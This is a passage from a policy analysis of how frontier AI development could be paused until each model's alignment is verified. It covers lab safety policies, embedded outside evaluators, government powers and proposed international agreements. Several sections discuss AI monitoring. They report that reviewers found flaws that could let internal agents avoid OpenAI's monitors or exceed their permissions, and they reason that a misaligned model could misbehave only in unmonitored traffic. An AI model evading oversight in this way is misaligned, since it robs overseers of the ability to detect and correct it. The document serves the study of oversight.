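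### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for their competitors' behaviour in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

The framework also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. OpenAI reasons that the rival's action could greatly increase the risk the world already faces, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's,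 and share information to support its claim that they are.

These constraints matter, but being "more protective" than a developer with almost no safeguards is a low standard. Several companies could also relax their safeguards one after another, each correctly judging that it added little to the total risk.

The reasoning behind a competitor clause applies better to misuse than to misalignment. If a freely available model already helps novices make a weapon, a second model that can do the same may add little danger. But a rival's misaligned model doesn't make OpenAI's less likely to sabotage its successor. A competitor clause in the verification rule would therefore need a different justification: that falling behind is worse than building on an unverified model.

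Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's first policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains the measures the company plans to take regardless of what other developers do. The other contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

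Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a blunter explanation from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

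Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

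Anthropic promises to gate if it has a lead, or if every other developer gates too. If several developers are close together and at least one is careless, its policy says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". Gating would require the largest sacrifice in this case, which may be the present one. Anthropic now says it has reached the threshold it uses to define "highly capable", and GPT-6.2 Astra is at the High level of OpenAI's own scale for AI self-improvement. The two companies' thresholds differ, but Anthropic would have trouble showing that no competitor was near. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

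People disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic gave up. Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited an earlier essay on such commitments, which promised to delay AI development "if needed" and, in that passage, made no exception for cases where rivals did not delay too. Others replied that the essay discussed escape clauses and expected most of the benefit to come through government policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. But he also credits the company for withdrawing the promise openly, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking it later.

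### What developers did when waiting was costly

Both companies held back work in 2026 at some disadvantage to themselves, which is more voluntary restraint than these documents would lead us to expect. When it explained its summer pause, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Computing figures from OpenAI suggest that a developer can hold back one model more easily than an outsider might suppose, because it can use most of the freed computing power for other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments on 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply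 that total use across the workloads in the analysis fell by only about 2%. But some of the diverted computing may produce discoveries that speed up the next generation, so the gate may restrain progress less than the fall in Astra's allocation suggests.

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model is better evidence of willingness to wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that no safety incident had caused the delay. He announced the delay 11 days after the company went public, when new shareholders might have wanted speed. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. The company could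 afford to wait because it had just raised $81.3 billion.

So the companies were more cautious in practice than their written policies required. Because these delays were voluntary, the companies can end them when a rival gets too close. The completed pauses show that a developer can keep a gate shut for a few weeks, but not that it would do so for a year while a competitor overtook it. Anthropic's current delay may become a better test if it continues well past January.

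### What public support for pacing changes

Employees of the leading companies argued for coordination in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in late July 2026. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In the letter, they acknowledge "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down alone.

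The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated research. Their statement does not ask anyone to pause. Some signatories went further individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, and compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

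Six weeks later, the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development, "even at a cost", within nine hours of each other, Berkowitz writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). By the end of November they were asking again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

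In a prisoner's dilemma, such statements change nothing unless somebody enforces them, because each company still gains by racing. In a stag hunt, they can matter a great deal. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will hold back, a credible signal that raises this estimate to 50% is enough to change A's best choice. A delay that sets a company back is a more credible signal than a letter, and a pause that outsiders can check is more credible still. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

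### Handing the frontier to less careful developers

Anthropic's argument for changing its policy is also the most serious objection to one developer gating alone. If the most careful developer waits, someone less careful will build the dangerous system first. In Carlsmith's example, that raises the chance of extinction from 50% to 60% and leaves the less careful side in charge if humanity survives. The careful developer may also lose the advanced models it needs for safety research, along with some of its influence over other companies and governments.

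Gating in some countries but not others also raises a political worry about who leads in AI. Anthropic argues in a paper on competition with China that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead AI development. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, since freely downloadable models from China are catching up with US models.

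The objection is weakest while the careful developer is ahead, since the developer can use part of its lead to wait without falling behind. Anthropic's paper says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. If that is right, the lead allows some time for verification, and protecting the lead could allow more without faster training.

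A developer also has to consider how much of its safety advantage it would lose by dropping its gate to stay ahead. Suppose its risk of causing extinction is 50% with a gate and 60% without one, and its rival's risk is 60%. Without the gate, it would be as dangerous as its rival, so it could no longer claim that winning made extinction less likely. It might still prefer to win for political reasons.

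Any developer can believe that it is the most careful one, and Carlsmith lists this belief among the reasons why companies and countries race. At most one of them can be right. A developer that relies on the objection should therefore have outside evidence that its models are better aligned than its rivals', and getting that evidence would require much of the verification that it wants to skip.

These replies are much weaker once the gating developer has lost its lead. A developer that holds back for years while others advance may keep its conscience clear but leave the world no safer. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that national regulation could solve this problem between companies in one country, but doubts that it would be enough between countries.

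A developer acting alone could reasonably keep a strict gate while it leads and make any further waiting depend on what its rivals do. If it then trains the next model because a rival is catching up, it should say publicly that it has not verified the previous model's alignment. OpenAI's competitor clause already requires the company to make a similar admission when it relaxes its safeguards.

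## Certification by developers and outside evaluators

The people best able to judge a model usually work for the company that built it, and they have the most to lose from refusing to certify it. Outside evaluators have less at stake but see only what the company shows them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, which gives some evidence of how well company staff and outsiders could each certify models.

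### What a certifier needs

Whoever certifies a model's alignment needs technical competence, access to the model and its training, financial independence from the developer, the ability to work quickly, and the power to refuse certification.

A competent evaluator can find flaws in a safety case that its authors missed, such as a test the model can easily recognise. Evaluators need access to the training process as well as the model, because tests of the finished model can miss faults in how the developer trained it. An evaluator who could only send prompts to Claude Mythos Preview would have had little chance of discovering that graders had seen its reasoning during training.

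A certifier benefits from approving the next advance if their salary, shares or next contract depend on the developer's sales. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer can still depend on it for models to study. Speed also matters. Anthropic completed three training runs between July and October 2026, so a six-month review would have described a model that the company had already superseded.

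If a certifier has the power to refuse, the next capability advance cannot begin until it agrees. A reviewer without that power can only publish its disagreement, as METR (2026) did in May when it concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This second criticism has looked stronger since November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for acceleration.

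### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to deploy a model and accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group also reports to the committee, but it cannot itself stop a model that the chief executive wants to release.

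OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning spread veto power more widely by letting any senior leader who reviews a training run block it. This is closer to what the verification rule requires because the veto applies to training, but everyone who holds it works for OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Listing those conditions would be useful in any alignment case. But the framework applies mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. Its risk tiers for loss of control describe capabilities, such as reliably evading detection, and OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory. Reviewers could follow the whole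 procedure without deciding whether a generation is aligned.

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since rewritten, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the deployment of potentially dangerous models. They had to notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, and the trustees can change the directors, but both bodies would have to act against a decision that management had already made, which is harder than withholding approval.

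Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required the company's AGI Safety Council to approve a safety case before a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could be generally deployed. When tests gave an early warning, that council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council could approve the response. This wording leaves unclear which council would prevail if they disagreed. The company wrote only that it "might" put further development on hold.

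OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, and executives announced both decisions. No refusal by the Safety Advisory Group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or any of Google's councils appears to be public. These bodies may have refused in private, or changed plans before anyone asked for a formal decision. Still, it is hard to judge how effective their power to refuse is until one of them has used it against management's wishes.

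### Amodei's proposal and what followed

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. These "embedded" evaluators would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

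METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent for an embedded team of outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. That exercise covered one month, whereas an embedded team could follow a model from the start of training.

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe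 all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. But the information that companies protect as trade secrets may also be evidence about risk.

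Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do honest and useful work, but it is a poor choice of certifier because its parent company has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

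Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much better. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that by mid-October, six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It gave up the right to block METR's publications, but can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly explain what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

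If a dispute like the one over GPT-6 Astra's reported "recurrent depth" arose at Anthropic, METR could examine the evidence and state its conclusion, but the exception for architecture might prevent it from showing readers why that conclusion was right.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Bank regulators can also order a bank to change its practices, but METR has no such power over Anthropic.

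### Three weeks inside OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood Research tried a more limited form of embedding at OpenAI before Amodei made his proposal. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity it covered and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or bypass it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that stayed on the premises.

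METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their intended permissions. It also estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

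That estimate affects how much a certifier can infer from clean records. Suppose monitors catch 80% of the misbehaviour in the traffic they cover, and misbehaviour is spread evenly across all traffic. OpenAI would then catch between 60% and 75% of all misbehaviour. If a misaligned model could identify unmonitored traffic, it could misbehave only there, and the monitors would catch none of it.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A certifier could therefore use the review as evidence that the flaws had existed, but would have only OpenAI's word that they had been fixed. The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review.

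METR and Redwood published their findings on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. By then OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, begun releasing Astra, and paused and resumed training again. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The reviewers could not disclose those redactions on their own, but they expected more transparency in future.

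Two researchers found real flaws in three weeks, which is a good result for outside access. But they were testing how well OpenAI could catch misbehaviour. A certifier of alignment would also have to judge how likely the models were to misbehave.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own embedded programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

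| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
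| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, including during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assessment in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, the longest published duration of any of these assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. Most outside testers have had far less access.

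The embedded assessment at OpenAI still falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving assessors' staff and choosing which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism.

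Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

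Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the firings give employees who notice a problem a reason to keep quiet.

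Zvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A verification rule would need that check even if the alignment research were excellent, because without it the developer could start the next training run before the certifier had decided.

Transluce negotiated the most promising term, under which it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and can take disputes over access there. The committee's members can then use outside evidence to ask the board to overrule management. Transluce will also publish which requests for more access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Its first assessment lasts only six weeks from early December, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller one in early 2027.

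| Possible certifier | Competence | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and safety groups | High | Full | Low | High | Yes, for those with a final say or veto |
| OpenAI's board committee | Needs expert advice | Reports from management and some assessors | Higher than management's | Depends on those reports | Through the board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Needs expert advice | Mostly through the company | No financial stake | Slow, if it has to replace directors | Indirect |
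| Faculty at Anthropic | Relevant expertise, but no public results yet | Employee-level in principle | Anthropic pays | Not yet known | None announced |
| METR at Anthropic | High, with six people | Close to an employee's | No fees, but needs access | Can work alongside development | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | High in their specialities | Selected models, data and staff | Varies | Six weeks to four months where announced | None |

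### Whether evaluators can afford to criticise

An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid upsetting that company, which can choose not to invite the evaluator back, narrow its next project or pick a friendlier rival. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the underlying problem is money, because evaluators need a viable way to fund their work.

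METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and largely does not depend on AI companies for money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no AI company could bankrupt it by ending a contract. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace.

METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its accounts, because it has so far criticized developers without losing access. In May it rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR also helped find flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI then chose it for another assessment.

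But those criticisms did not stop either company from doing anything. If METR could block a training run worth billions of dollars, the company would care much more about who the certifier was and might look for a more agreeable one. To reduce this risk, a developer could appoint a certifier for several generations at once and give up the right to dismiss it for refusing certification. Having someone other than the developer appoint the certifier would be better still.

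Publishing the limits of a review also helps. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. If an evaluator can announce that a company refused to provide the evidence for an important claim, a certifier can count the missing evidence against the company, and under the verification rule it should.

### Whether enough people can do the work

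In 2024, METR had 20 employees and was the only safety-testing organisation to have worked with leading AI companies, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and many other researchers worried that governments and companies were relying on safety tests that did not yet exist. The field now has more money and more organisations, but still no accepted test that would establish alignment.

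Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

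A rough calculation supports part of his argument. One of Anthropic's automated systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Six evaluators who each read 20 a day for five days would cover 600. A random sample of that size would almost certainly include a problem present in 1% of the transcripts, but would have only about a 6% chance of including a problem present in one in 10,000.

Evaluators can do better by testing the system that selects transcripts for human review, for example by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it reaches the reviewers. The two researchers at OpenAI took this approach to look for general weaknesses in the monitoring without having to read all the traffic. A small team can therefore find serious faults, but if it finds none, it cannot conclude that none exist.

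AI can help evaluators with the reading, but it can also make mistakes. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt found that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Evaluators using such agents would need time to check the agents' work, and should not rely on the model under review to investigate itself.

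Some protections for trade secrets would make the shortage of evaluators worse. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but each company would need its own team, and fewer evaluators could compare how different developers handle the same problem.

### Requiring two approvals

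A developer could let an outside evaluator block the next training run by committing not to start it until both its own leaders and the evaluator had approved the safety case. Suppose the leaders and the evaluator would each approve 30% of misaligned models and refuse 10% of aligned ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both approvals would lower the share of misaligned models approved to 9% but raise the share of aligned models refused to 19%.

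Most of the benefit of an outside evaluator disappears if it relies on the developer's tests, because both will then tend to miss the same misaligned models. It would need to design some of its own tests and run them on models the developer has not released. For that work, METR wants access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

The commitment would also last only as long as the developer kept it, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

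## Certification by governments and international bodies

A law could make a developer's promise to wait binding. But in the European Union, Britain and the United States, no public body yet has a standing power to refuse permission for a training run because the previous model's alignment is unverified. Existing powers mostly concern release, or information about models that developers have already trained.

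### What public bodies can do now

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

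However, the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. If a company used a model only to build its successor, the Commission would have little to restrict. The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also covers development. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks, including loss of control, are acceptable. This is fairly close to the verification rule, but the developer decides what is acceptable.

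The US government has shown that it can cut off access to a released model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

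The government's concern was a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports Anthropic's complaint that officials had described the flaw only verbally. The company said it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AISI and others before release. Taking part in those tests evidently did not amount to certification. The order did not forbid Anthropic from training a successor.

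AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with developers and cannot veto a release. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks was useful evidence but had no legal effect. Under an executive order of 2 June, the US government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's supporting framework is voluntary and was still secret in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

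The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to monitor alignment during training as well as deployment. But the auditor assesses whether the controls work, not whether the model is aligned, and each company can choose its own auditor and methods.

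According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that had signed the accord agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

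State laws could improve the auditors. California's SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, while AB 1405 would set registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September, when Lehane announced OpenAI's support for them. Such rules might prevent a company from choosing an auditor whose owner does other business with it. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. A developer that completed training runs as often as Anthropic did between July and October 2026 could finish nine or more between audits.

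### What Congress is considering

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them, though it is still a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal deployment as well as release. CAISI could also limit how fast developers increase capabilities or the resources used to develop them.

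A regulator could use that last power to set *Δ*. A limit on growth alone would only control the pace of development, so the regulator would also have to make each advance depend on evidence about the previous model. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a developer could keep training a successor to a model that had failed. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

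Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Two members of Congress introduced it in response to the Hugging Face attack, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The bill would probably not have covered that attack, because the attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

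Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running. The pause would end once that process was running, whether or not any model had passed review.

| Arrangement | Furthest power over a frontier model | What the verification rule would still need |
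|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can stop release in the EU | Authority over training before release |
| US export controls | Can stop access, as in June | A test of alignment |
| US and UK institutes | Can obtain information by agreement | Power to refuse |
| White House accord | None, because companies audit themselves voluntarily | A common standard and a binding veto |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | None through their rules for assessors | A duty to pass an assessment before training |
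| SB 315 | Audits provide information from 2028 | Reviews as frequent as new generations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Could limit the growth of capability | Passage, and a link between growth and alignment |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67, and Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate.

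### Licences like those for reactors and aircraft

Pachocki wants companies' safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Because the bars apply to development, they could hold back training as well as release. He suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them, but does not choose among these or specify what evidence a company would need to meet them.

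Auditors already have some of the necessary skills, but only a law can give them a lasting veto. A national agency can have a veto over companies in its own country, and an international body could bind rivals in several countries if their governments allowed it. OpenAI has asked for an international organisation that can slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

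The gate could work like nuclear licensing. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. An AI developer would similarly need one permit to train a model and another to use it. The regulator would examine evidence about the previous generation and the plan for the next before allowing training, then examine the new model itself before allowing its use. This procedure would include both the backward-looking and forward-looking versions of the rule, but the regulator could not expect a forward-looking case as precise as a reactor designer's.

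In aviation, a regulator certifies a design, and each aircraft then has to conform to it. Checking conformity would be easy for AI because copies of a model are identical. Deciding when a changed design needs a new review is much harder. American regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a modification of an older aircraft and left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and investigators found that a new flight-control system had contributed to both crashes. An AI certifier could make a similar mistake by treating each model as a minor variation on one it had already approved.

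Aviation regulators also learned a lot from investigating crashes. An AI regulator can learn from small incidents in the same way, but not from a successful takeover.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter measure than licensing. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI capabilities from advancing, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing models.

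The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would ban another run of that size.

To enforce the limits, coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 could evade the approval requirement by reaching 10²² operations in about a week, but it would take about two years to reach the outright ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

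Limiting computation would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in just over two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model that would take 10²⁵ operations today. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which makes enforcing the ban somewhat more feasible than it sounds.

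The conditions for resuming development are open to negotiation. They might include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving relevant problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to carry out the work. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

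These conditions require much more than showing that generation *n* is aligned. The verification rule allows one limited advance after each success, whereas these conditions hold capability flat until researchers are ready for superintelligence. Researchers would have to build their record on existing or weaker models, so Belrose's warning that alignment research would stagnate during a halt applies especially strongly here. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would handle certification, and either country might withhold approval because it expected the other to gain more from resuming.

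The plan was also easier to carry out when it was drafted in 2025. Its aim was to stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, which suggests that this point is near or has already passed.

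### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which has tens of thousands of signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not say who would certify that these conditions had been met, and the ban would not stop developers from building many generations of AI below superintelligence.

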